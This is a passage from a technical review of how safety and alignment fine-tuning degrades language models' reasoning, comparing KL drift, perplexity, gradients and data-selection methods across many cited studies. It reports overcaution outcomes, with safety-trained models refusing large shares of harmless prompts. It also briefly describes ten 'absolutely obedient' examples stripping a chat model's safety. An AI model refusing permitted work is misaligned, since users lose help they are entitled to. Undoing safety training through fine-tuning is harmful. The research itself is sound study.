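KL(fine-tuned model ‖ starting model) = KL(data ‖ starting model).

Writing out the definition splits the right-hand side in two:

KL(data ‖ starting model) = −Σ data(y) ln start(y) − ( −Σ data(y) ln data(y) ).

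The first part is the cross-entropy, the starting model's average loss on the answers, which equals the logarithm of its perplexity. The second is the data's entropy, or how unpredictable the answers are even to someone who knows exactly how they were produced. If the cross-entropy is 1.2 nats per token and the entropy is 0.8, the drift would be the difference, 0.4 nats per token. This is a possible rationale for the perplexity studies, since perplexity would rank datasets by drift if they all had the same entropy.

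Developers rarely know the entropy of the answers in an alignment dataset, because the dataset usually has one answer per prompt, which doesn't show how different a second answer might have been. With a cross-entropy of 1.2 nats, the drift could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1.2 nats. It also depends on training. If a model memorizes the single answer to each prompt, its output entropy on those prompts falls to nearly zero and its drift approaches the full 1.2 nats. The drift might be only about 0.4 nats if the model learns the general manner of the answers instead.

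A developer can calculate the divergence in one case, when another model wrote the answers, its probabilities are available, and nobody has filtered or edited the answers. The developer then scores each answer under both models and averages the log ratio. This measurement might have helped in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), where researchers used answers from Qwen3-32B to train two smaller models. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which the paper attributes to the closer match between the two Qwen models. But unlike Qwen3-14B-Base, Gemma had already had instruction training, so it also had more capability to lose.

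Even with the entropy known, real training doesn't fit the data exactly, and the order of the KL divergence is the opposite of the one in *RL's Razor*. Take a model that starts half of its answers with a greeting and half without, and a dataset in which every answer has one. The table shows the drift for different results of training:

| Probability of a greeting after training | KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) | KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) |
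|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 0.69 | infinite |

The calculation before training gives 0.69 in every case. The training settings determine which row the model ends up in, so a gentle run could drift less than a fifth as much as forecast. In the last column, drift keeps growing as the model becomes more certain, long after the other measure has leveled off. The two orders predicted forgetting almost equally well in the image task, so the order may be the smallest of these problems, but that comparison doesn't cover language models.

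### Why on-policy data should keep drift small

A developer also knows in advance where the training answers will come from. On-policy answers should cause little drift, because the model already gives them reasonable probability. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. Those correct answers follow the model's own distribution with the mistakes removed, which is the closest correct distribution from the image task. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to the solution with the smallest KL(fine-tuned model ‖ starting model) among all perfect solutions. The proof assumes that the set of distributions the model can represent has a particular geometric shape, and they acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy this.

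Many versions of reinforcement learning also differ from SFT by pushing the model away from wrong answers. To separate the effect of this push from that of on-policy training, they trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods. Models trained with the two on-policy methods, one with the push and one without, drifted less and forgot less than models trained with the two methods that used fixed answers, and the push made little difference.

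*Retaining by Doing* reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After SFT on a larger model's answers to MMLU questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 11.1 points on MMLU but lost 38.5 on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's penalty on drift made little difference in most cases, so the most likely reason it avoided forgetting is that it trains on on-policy answers. Joshi and colleagues later avoided forgetting in this MMLU case with gentler SFT.

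The paper's explanation starts with why one might expect SFT to preserve old behavior better than reinforcement learning does. SFT minimizes KL(target ‖ model), which heavily penalizes a model for giving little probability to anything in the target, while reinforcement learning corresponds to KL(model ‖ target), which lets a model ignore parts of the target. The researchers simulated both objectives with bell curves on a line, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and measured forgetting as lost overlap with the old curve.

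When the model was a single bell curve, SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning. By the time each method had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new task, SFT had lost 0.64 of the old overlap and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70. A single curve has to leave the old position to reach the new one, and SFT loses less because it stretches the curve across both. Reinforcement learning forgot less when the model had two curves, one of which already covered the old knowledge. It moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost unchanged, while SFT took probability from the first and lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was further away.

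A language model probably resembles the two-curve case more closely, but the simulation has no prompts. Its old and new behavior share the same total probability, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. A real model has a separate distribution for each prompt and can change its answers to chemistry questions without taking probability from its answers about history. Forgetting across prompts has to come from shared weights, which the simulation leaves out.

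On-policy training can also cause forgetting within the new task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning learned to solve some of their training problems but lost the ability to solve others. These losses were small on coding.

*Retaining by Doing* tested ordinary SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written before training. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning MMLU questions this way. Qwen models forgot little or nothing when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data. So the answers apparently have to be updated as the model changes, and a developer can't measure the likelihood of the later answers before training because they haven't been written yet.

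### Ranking datasets by drift

Those experiments also include a comparison close to the choice a developer faces. The same models learned the same tasks by SFT, once from their own correct answers and once from correct answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If drift predicts forgetting well, the set that causes more drift should cause more forgetting.

| Model and new task | Capability loss, own answers | Drift, own answers | Capability loss, 70B answers | Drift, 70B answers |
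|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 |

It did so in only two of the six rows, the ones for instructions. The model's own answers caused less forgetting in three rows and more in three, so knowing who wrote the answers was no better than chance for predicting forgetting. GRPO had both the least drift and the least forgetting in every case, which accounts for much of the overall correlation of 0.52 between drift and forgetting. Without the GRPO runs, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.37, which isn't statistically significant for 12 runs. Drift therefore separated reinforcement learning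 from SFT much better than it separated one SFT dataset from another. These runs used a high learning rate of 0.0001, and a lower rate might give a clearer ranking.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the same idea on models learning from documents. They trained instruction-tuned models on invented news stories or biomedical texts, using ordinary fine-tuning and several variants meant to reduce forgetting. Then they correlated drift on the training documents with the loss on two tests:

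| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the eight correlations are negative, meaning that models that drifted more tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant. A measured value of −0.55 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.47. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting overall, which left less to predict. These results do not replicate the strong relationship in *RL's Razor*, but the test is too small to refute it.

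Two other results from the same experiments are harder to reconcile with the drift account. First, for all four models and both sets of documents, instruction-following scores were lower when the models trained on versions they had rewritten in their own words than when they trained on the originals, even though rewriting should have brought the data closer to what they would naturally write. With Qwen3-8B and the news stories, the score fell from 85.5 to 75.5 with the originals and to 49.9 with the rewritten versions. Second, the effects of penalizing drift were uneven. On the news stories, the penalty cut Qwen2.5-3B's loss in mathematics from 13.4 points to 1.1 but increased Llama's loss in instruction following from 17.1 points to 20.4.

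### Drift on old prompts and on new ones

There is a mathematical guarantee linking drift to forgetting, but it applies to drift on prompts from the old task. *TMS* (2026) proves that when a score runs from 0 to 1, fine-tuning can change its average by at most the average of

√( 2 KL(fine-tuned model ‖ starting model) ),

where the KL divergence covers whole answers to the old prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a tighter inequality, which would halve this limit. Even then it is loose, because the divergence for an answer is the sum over its tokens. With 100 tokens and a drift of just 0.002 nats per token, the divergence is 0.2 and the tighter limit is √0.1, or about 32 percentage points.

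Neither proof covers drift on new prompts, which Shenfeld and colleagues measured. They found that training steps with more drift on the digits tended to point in a direction that increased the loss on clothing, but they acknowledge that nobody has explained why. The relationship could depend on how much the two tasks share, in which case a curve fitted to one kind of alignment data might not work for another. It probably also depends on the model, since *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that larger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness as drift increased.

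Drift on old prompts can also be harmless, because a model can reword an answer without making it wrong. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model had drifted further on the old tasks than the SFT model, yet performed better on them. This result comes from a single model, and it doesn't compare the two methods directly because the final model received both kinds of training.

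### Abilities added late

Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the abilities that had improved most between the pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version (instruction following, mathematics and coding) also suffered most from further fine-tuning. Across seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for the fourth, Qwen3-8B. The earlier gain can be measured before the further fine-tuning begins, so it can serve as a warning sign.

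The correlations are somewhat inflated because both quantities use the instruction-tuned model's score. If that score is too high by chance, the earlier gain and the later loss both look larger. Chance can't explain the whole pattern, since instruction following had improved by 23 to 70 points. The result also fits the evidence from OLMo 2 that models more easily forget what was unlikely under the pretrained model. A developer could use these gains to decide which abilities to test most carefully, but the gains are the same for every candidate dataset. They are also unavailable when the starting model has had no instruction training.

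## Whether the predictors work on safety data

Most of the forecasting studies trained models on science questions, code or general instructions. Safety data is a harder test because its answers are often short and repetitive. The largest capability losses occur in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Training a model to reason tends to weaken its refusals, so developers often add safety training afterwards.

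### The safety tax in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained all of its weights on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers, using five passes and a learning rate of 0.00005. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning before each refusal is always "I should not answer this question!" The other dataset was a sample of SafeChain, in which a larger DeepSeek model reasons at length about each request. The last column below shows how many of 1,000 new harmful questions led to harmful answers.

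| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B (starting model) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated the model's harmful answers, but it lowered its reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse than Qwen-32B-Instruct was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points. The distance and likelihood views would probably both rank the two datasets correctly, since DirectRefusal's one-sentence refusals are very unlike a reasoning model's usual working. But a random guess would also rank two datasets correctly half the time. A forecast based on the amount of training text would rank them incorrectly, because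 SafeChain's examples are much longer.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other reasoning models, using only GPQA. After SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 1.0 point, or two of the 198 questions. They conjecture that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the data. However, harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the model also learned less from the familiar data. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points after SafeChain, and its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, so a model can lose capability without becoming safer.

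### The same data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the conjecture about familiar data directly in a follow-up study, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had s1.1-7B rephrase the reasoning and answers in three safety datasets, then trained it on either the original or the rewritten version. They kept the original text if a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or contained comments about the rewriting task. The training settings were the same as in the earlier study. The reasoning score is the average of four tests (GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro), and the safety score is the average share of safe responses on three others.

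| Training data | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.8 | | 38.3 | |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the safety data recovered 30.2 points on DirectRefusal and 21.2 on R1-ACT, with little or no loss of safety. The requests and the decisions to refuse stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the wording of safety data matters. Because safety held up, the result also answers the objection that familiar data does less harm only because it teaches less.

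The average gain on STAR-1 was just 3.4 points, partly because the original version had done less damage. DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's reasoning, usually four to eight paragraphs in a think-aloud style similar to s1.1-7B's, so rewriting had less to fix. Rewriting may also have made some examples less natural. In one published case, a trace that began "Okay, so the user is asking" became a terse summary with headings for the safety decision and the response plan. Rewriting raised the MATH500 score by 10.1 points and the GPQA and GSM8K scores by about 3.5 each, but lowered MMLU-Pro from 11.0% to 7.6%. Without MMLU-Pro, the average gain would be 5.7 points.

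Xie and colleagues attribute the losses to a gap between the data's distribution and the model's. As evidence, they compared each fine-tuned model's answers to MATH500 problems with the starting model's answers, using measures of shared wording and shared meaning. Models with less similar answers had lost more reasoning ability. But these similarities, like drift, can be measured only after training, and they are close to being another measure of the damage, since a refusal to answer a mathematics problem shares few words with a solution. Scoring the original and rewritten datasets under the starting model would have tested the explanation before training.

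Rewriting also changes several properties at once. DirectRefusal's reasoning is identical in all 1,000 examples, and rewriting replaces it with many different sentences, so the benefit could come from variety as well as familiarity. Rewritten answers can be longer and suggest legal alternatives. Rewriting doesn't always help, either. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models lost more instruction-following ability after training on their own rewrites of documents.

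### How well the losses replicate

Xie and colleagues ran two more experiments on how the amount of unfamiliar data affects the loss. When they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The runs that scored 16.4% and 29.0% both seem to use 600 original examples, and Xie and colleagues don't explain the 12.6-point difference. The two experiments may have used different samples of the data. They may also have used different tests, since 66.4% is higher than the starting model's four-test average.

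The two studies disagree even more on the 32-billion-parameter model. Both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes, and both found a final GPQA score of about 35.4%. On MATH500, however, Huang and colleagues measured a drop of 42.8 points, from 91.6% to 48.8%, while Xie and colleagues measured a drop of 18.2 points, from 92.6% to 74.4%. Even with a perfect description of the data, a single forecast would have been wrong by at least 12 points for one of the studies.

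### The same refusals with gentler training

All the large losses above come from training every weight at a learning rate of 0.00005. Joshi and colleagues found that this rate could cause severe forgetting with other kinds of data, so the safety tax may also depend heavily on the training settings.

Xie and colleagues also tried a lighter method, QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a compressed copy of the model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model trained on the original DirectRefusal kept its reasoning, averaging 58.0%, but became no safer. Its scores on the three safety tests matched the starting model's to the last published digit. Training on the rewritten data with the same settings raised safety to 98.7% and left reasoning at 59.2%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that unlikely text causes larger updates, because the original data, which was less familiar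 to the model, apparently changed almost nothing. A fault in the run on the original data is one possible explanation.

In other experiments, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the original DirectRefusal data to train three DeepSeek reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse. With full training, the models became safer but lost reasoning ability. With LoRA matrices of rank one, the smallest possible, they became about as safe and kept most of their reasoning ability, apart from slight drops such as the 14B model's on coding. The researchers propose that refusing requires changing the weights in only a few directions, whereas full training changes them in many. However, when they gave safety training to an ordinary instruction-tuned model, LoRA did not protect its ability to follow instructions.

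Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) provide the widest comparison in *ThinkSafe*. They used LoRA to train seven reasoning models on several safety datasets, including one that each model wrote for itself. For this last dataset, they told each model that a prompt was harmful and to refuse it, recorded its reasoning and answer, and discarded anything a safety classifier rejected. They also included the model's own answers to harmless prompts. The table shows each model's capability loss, averaged over four reasoning tests, and the share of harmless prompts it refused after DirectRefusal.

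| Starting model | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Self-written | Harmless prompts refused after DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.3 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.9 | 3.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −2.7 | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.9 | −2.6 | −2.5 | −2.3 | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −3.5 | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 43.6% |
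| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 50.0% |

DirectRefusal never lowered scores by more than 4.7 points here, compared with 39.3 in the experiment on s1.1-7B. The models and the settings both differ, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw the same contrast between LoRA and full training within a single model.

The ranking of the datasets by damage also differs between studies. SafeChain did less damage than DirectRefusal to all three models in the original safety-tax study, but more damage to the three smallest Qwen3 models in Lee and colleagues' study. There is also little support for the conjecture that SafeChain does little damage to DeepSeek models because another DeepSeek model wrote it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B lost 3.6 points after training on SafeChain, while Qwen3-8B gained 2.6. However, Lee and colleagues trained on each existing dataset with its creators' settings, so some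 of these differences may not come from the data.

When most effects are this small, the treatment of negative losses (score gains) matters. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses gradient projection to protect reasoning during safety training, defines the safety tax as zero whenever the score rises, so noise alone can produce an apparent tax. If the true loss is zero and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average tax would still be about 0.4 points.

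### Perplexity measured before training

Lee and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the safety datasets under the starting models, so their study directly tests the likelihood view. For Qwen3-1.7B, the perplexity was 1.55 for the self-written data and 7.35 for STAR-1. The likelihood view therefore predicts a larger capability loss from STAR-1, but the model's reasoning score rose by 0.15 points after training on STAR-1 and fell by 0.48 points after training on the self-written data. Both changes are too small to mean much, so a nearly fivefold difference in perplexity produced no visible difference in capability loss.

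The self-written data did better than STAR-1 on five of the seven models, and its average advantage across all seven was 1.9 points. This is the direction the likelihood view predicts, but the self-written data also included answers to harmless prompts in the model's usual style, which may have helped preserve reasoning.

The effect was much larger when Lee and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on safety data written by another, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. Imitating a weaker reasoner could explain part of the drop, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also reports that reasoning traces from smaller models reduce a student's general ability. But Qwen3-1.7B ended at about 42%, well below the DeepSeek model's own 54%, so imitation can't explain all of it. This result is the best evidence in Lee and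 colleagues' study that a mismatch between the model that writes the data and the model trained on it can do serious harm, even with LoRA.

The format of safety data can affect reasoning scores even when the model being trained wrote the data itself. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the self-written refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 44.0% to 42.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupted the models' usual way of responding. A forecaster could check for this before training by counting the examples without reasoning.

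Reasoning length is a less consistent predictor. On s1.1-7B, the original dataset with the shortest reasoning, DirectRefusal, did the most damage, and STAR-1, which has long traces, did the least. But Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, and in some Qwen3 models SafeChain's long traces did more harm than DirectRefusal's single sentence.

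Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, measured how Llama-3-8B, a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, responded to four kinds of answer before any training. They used the same four harmful prompts for each kind and computed gradients only for the last layer.

| Answer to a harmful prompt | Loss | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
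| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
| Natural answer written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.3 |

The starting model assigned almost as low a likelihood to a standard fixed refusal as to an irrelevant sentence. If these losses are averages per token, the perplexity is about 850 for the fixed refusal and 3.4 for the natural answer. Both likelihood and gradient size therefore indicate a high risk of capability loss from training on fixed refusals.

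High perplexity in the safety data didn't correspond to a visible loss of general ability. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on mixtures of 1,000 harmful prompts and 9,000 ordinary instructions, varying only the answers to the harmful prompts. The models' answers to ordinary instructions overlapped with reference answers about as much whichever kind of refusal they had learned. The ordinary instructions may have protected those abilities, since they made up 90% of the data. Overlap with reference answers is also a weak test that could miss a decline in mathematics. Still, high perplexity in the safety data is little use for predicting capability loss unless the forecast also accounts for the rest of the mixture.

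Perplexity was related to a different outcome, how much of their safety models kept when Zhang and colleagues later trained them on harmless instructions. Models kept more if their safety answers had lower perplexity under the original model. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.67 within each combination of model and safety dataset, but fell to 0.28 when they pooled all the results. They computed this perplexity on the fine-tuned models' answers, so the relationship isn't a forecast from the training data.

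### Lost abilities and missing answers

A model can fail a mathematics test because it has lost the ability to solve the problems, or because it refuses, skips the working or leaves the answer blank. Several of the scores on s1.1-7B suggest the second kind of failure. After training on R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Guessing would earn about 10%, since most questions have ten options, so the model probably didn't give valid answers to many of them.

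A model could easily learn that behavior from R1-ACT. In 859 of its 959 examples, the reasoning ends with a statement that no further consideration is necessary, and the final answer is empty. But the rewritten version kept the empty answers and still recovered 21.2 points, so the empty answers can't account for most of the damage.

The limit on answer length also affects the scores. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, which may cut off long reasoning. They measured 26.7% on AIME24 for s1.1-32B before safety training, while Huang and colleagues measured 40.0%, a difference of only four questions out of 30. With the 5,000-token limit, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers, scored 57.4%. If safety training shortens a model's reasoning, a tight limit could hide some of the capability loss,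 because the model would be cut off less often after training.

Refusal is another possible cause. Before training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, s1.1-7B complied with all of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest; afterward, it complied with only about half. Xie and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on stock phrases from the safety data, and they think similar phrases explain the low overlap with the starting model's answers on MATH500.

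However, an over-refusal score is a poor substitute for a mathematics test, because refusing harmless prompts and losing reasoning ability don't always go together. STAR-1 caused the smallest reasoning loss of the three original datasets but as many mistaken refusals as DirectRefusal. R1-ACT caused a reasoning loss of 36.7 points, but the model complied with 81.2% of the harmless prompts. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B refused 32% of harmless prompts after DirectRefusal and lost only 0.2 points of reasoning.

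In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues offer a way to tell whether a model has lost an ability or has only stopped showing it. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on data about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

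To check whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% at step 150 and was still 96% at the end of the retraining. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept that knowledge and stopped using it properly. They call this spurious forgetting. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that the disruption often affects only the first few tokens of an answer. If so, DirectRefusal is especially risky, because it trains the model to begin its reasoning with the same few words every time.

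Zheng and colleagues reduced the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100% to 0% with ten examples that taught it to be absolutely obedient, then restored it to about 99% with ten refusals. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the average safety score of s1.1-7B from 38.3% to 89.3%. These results suggest that both models had retained the ability to refuse, but they don't show that reasoning survives safety training.

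A recovery test for reasoning would briefly retrain the safety-trained model on some mathematics problems and test it on others. The result would be harder to interpret than with invented biographies, where facts about one person can't be worked out from facts about another. A method for solving equations carries over to new problems, so the model might relearn the ability instead of recovering it. Relearning is plausible because the s1.1 models originally learned their long reasoning from a small set of examples. Giving the same retraining to a model that never had the ability would help distinguish relearning from recovery.

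A forecast should therefore predict at least how often the model will fail to give a valid answer and how accurate its valid answers will be. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems before safety training. Afterwards it refuses 40, attempts 60 and solves 45, a capability loss of 35 points. If the refused problems were of typical difficulty, the model would have solved 32 of them before training, so refusals account for 32 points of the loss and worse reasoning for 3. A developer could reduce the 32 points by changing the format or adding harmless prompts, even if nothing could be done about the other 3.

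Invalid answers and reasoning errors probably need different predictors. The share of examples with a fixed opening, an empty answer or no reasoning may help predict invalid answers. Likelihood and gradients are more likely to predict errors in the reasoning itself. A predictor fitted to the total capability loss would not separate these causes, and its forecasts could fail if a developer changed the refusal template.

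### Preference data

Much safety training uses pairs of answers instead of single ones, and there the usual likelihood score needs rethinking. In Direct Preference Optimization, the loss on a pair is

loss = −ln σ(βm),

m = ln[ p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ] − ln[ p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ],

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting behavior. Before the first step, p equals p₀, so m is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, for every pair. The initial training loss is the same for harmless and harmful datasets and can't rank them.

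Gradients do differ at the start. Let g_chosen and g_rejected be the gradients that SFT would produce on the two answers. One plain step at learning rate η changes the loss on an old ability by about

−½ηβ g_cap · (g_chosen − g_rejected).

If SFT on either answer in a preference pair would disturb mathematical ability equally, the two effects cancel when the model trains on the pair, however unlikely both answers are. Training on two answers in the same unfamiliar style could therefore do less harm than SFT on the chosen answer alone. The perplexity of the chosen answer does not reflect this cancellation, so a forecaster should at least score both answers.

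The available experiments don't show that familiar preference data protects ability. Zhang and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 safety prompts, using either the dataset's existing pairs or pairs selected from 50 answers the model had written itself. The models trained on their own answers were safer or about as safe, but their answers to ordinary instructions overlapped slightly less with the reference answers (18.7 versus 20.8 for Mistral, 28.7 versus 29.6 for Alpaca, and 16.5 versus 17.9 for Vicuna). These differences could reflect style more than ability, and they nearly vanished after further training on ordinary instructions.

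*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes earlier selection methods for treating quality as a property of the data alone, when the value of a preference pair also depends on the model, the training settings and the objective. The same criticism applies to forecasts of capability loss. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the alignment tax specifically for Direct Preference Optimization. A useful test in that setting would compare preference datasets that teach equally safe behavior and measure mathematics, coding and factual recall before and after each run.

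## Whether choosing data by these scores protects capabilities

Developers often have more alignment data than they want to train on, so they must choose a subset, which is known as data selection. This provides a practical test of the predictors. If a score forecasts what training on an example will do, training on the best-scoring examples should produce a better model than training on a random sample of the same size.

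In principle, choosing data by even a weak predictor's scores should help protect capabilities. Suppose the scores and the true effects of the examples are both normally distributed and have correlation r. The top 5% of scores average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the effects of those examples average 2.06r standard deviations above the mean. At r = 0.1, that is still an average advantage of about 0.2 standard deviations per example. But this calculation assumes that the effects add up. If the top examples are near-copies, the second adds little to the effect of the first, so choosing the highest-scoring examples can produce a poor set even when every individual score is accurate.

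A fair comparison of score-selected and randomly selected data uses the same number of training tokens for each, not just the same number of examples, because many scores rank long or short answers higher. It includes several random samples, since a single one could do unusually well by chance. It also counts the compute used for scoring, which a developer choosing at random could use for more training. Measuring capability loss requires testing the model's existing abilities before and after fine-tuning, which most selection studies don't do.

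### Matching the gradients of a wanted task

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, select examples whose gradients resemble those of a task the developer wants to improve. The method has four steps:

1. Train LoRA matrices on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, and save a copy of the model after each pass.
2. For each copy, compute the update Adam would make on every example in the pool, and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection.
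3. Compress the gradients of a few examples of the wanted task in the same way. Each pool example's score is its cosine similarity to them, weighted by the learning rate and added up over the four copies.
4. Train a fresh model on the 5% of the pool with the highest scores.

Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of a gradient. Gradients averaged over a long answer tend to be small, so the dot product used in influence estimates favors short answers, and selecting data with it gave markedly worse results.

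The pool had about 270,000 examples. These are the scores of Llama-2-7B on MMLU, on TyDi QA (questions about passages in nine languages) and on BBH (hard reasoning problems):

| Training data | MMLU | TyDi QA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| 5% chosen with the starting model's gradients | 46.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| 5% chosen with LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
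| The whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 | 49.6 |

LESS beat random choice in all nine combinations of three models and three tests, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. Without the warm-up training in step 1, that advantage almost disappeared. The test without warm-up also differed in using plain gradients, because Adam's running averages don't exist before training, but anyone forecasting from an untouched model has the same problem. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that gradients from the start of safety training failed to protect factual recall. The success of LESS is therefore better evidence for trial runs than for gradients measured before training.

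The scores carried over between models surprisingly well. Llama-2-13B averaged 54.0 when trained on data selected with Llama-2-7B's gradients, compared with 53.1 when trained on data selected with its own. Much of what LESS measures must therefore depend on the data and the task rather than the model, so a developer could score the data with a smaller model. That would save time, since computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU.

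### Similarity inside the model

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method, RDS+, which compares the model's internal representations. It runs the starting model over each example and averages the last layer's hidden states across the tokens, weighted by position. It does the same for some sample questions from the wanted task. It then cycles through the sample questions, each time selecting the most similar example still in the pool, until the set is full.

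They tested it against other methods on Llama 2 7B, with pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million examples. For the first two columns below, they chose 10,000 examples separately for each of seven tests. For the third, they chose one set of 326,000 examples for all seven. The results for random selection average three draws, while they ran each of the other methods once.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
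|---|---|---|---|
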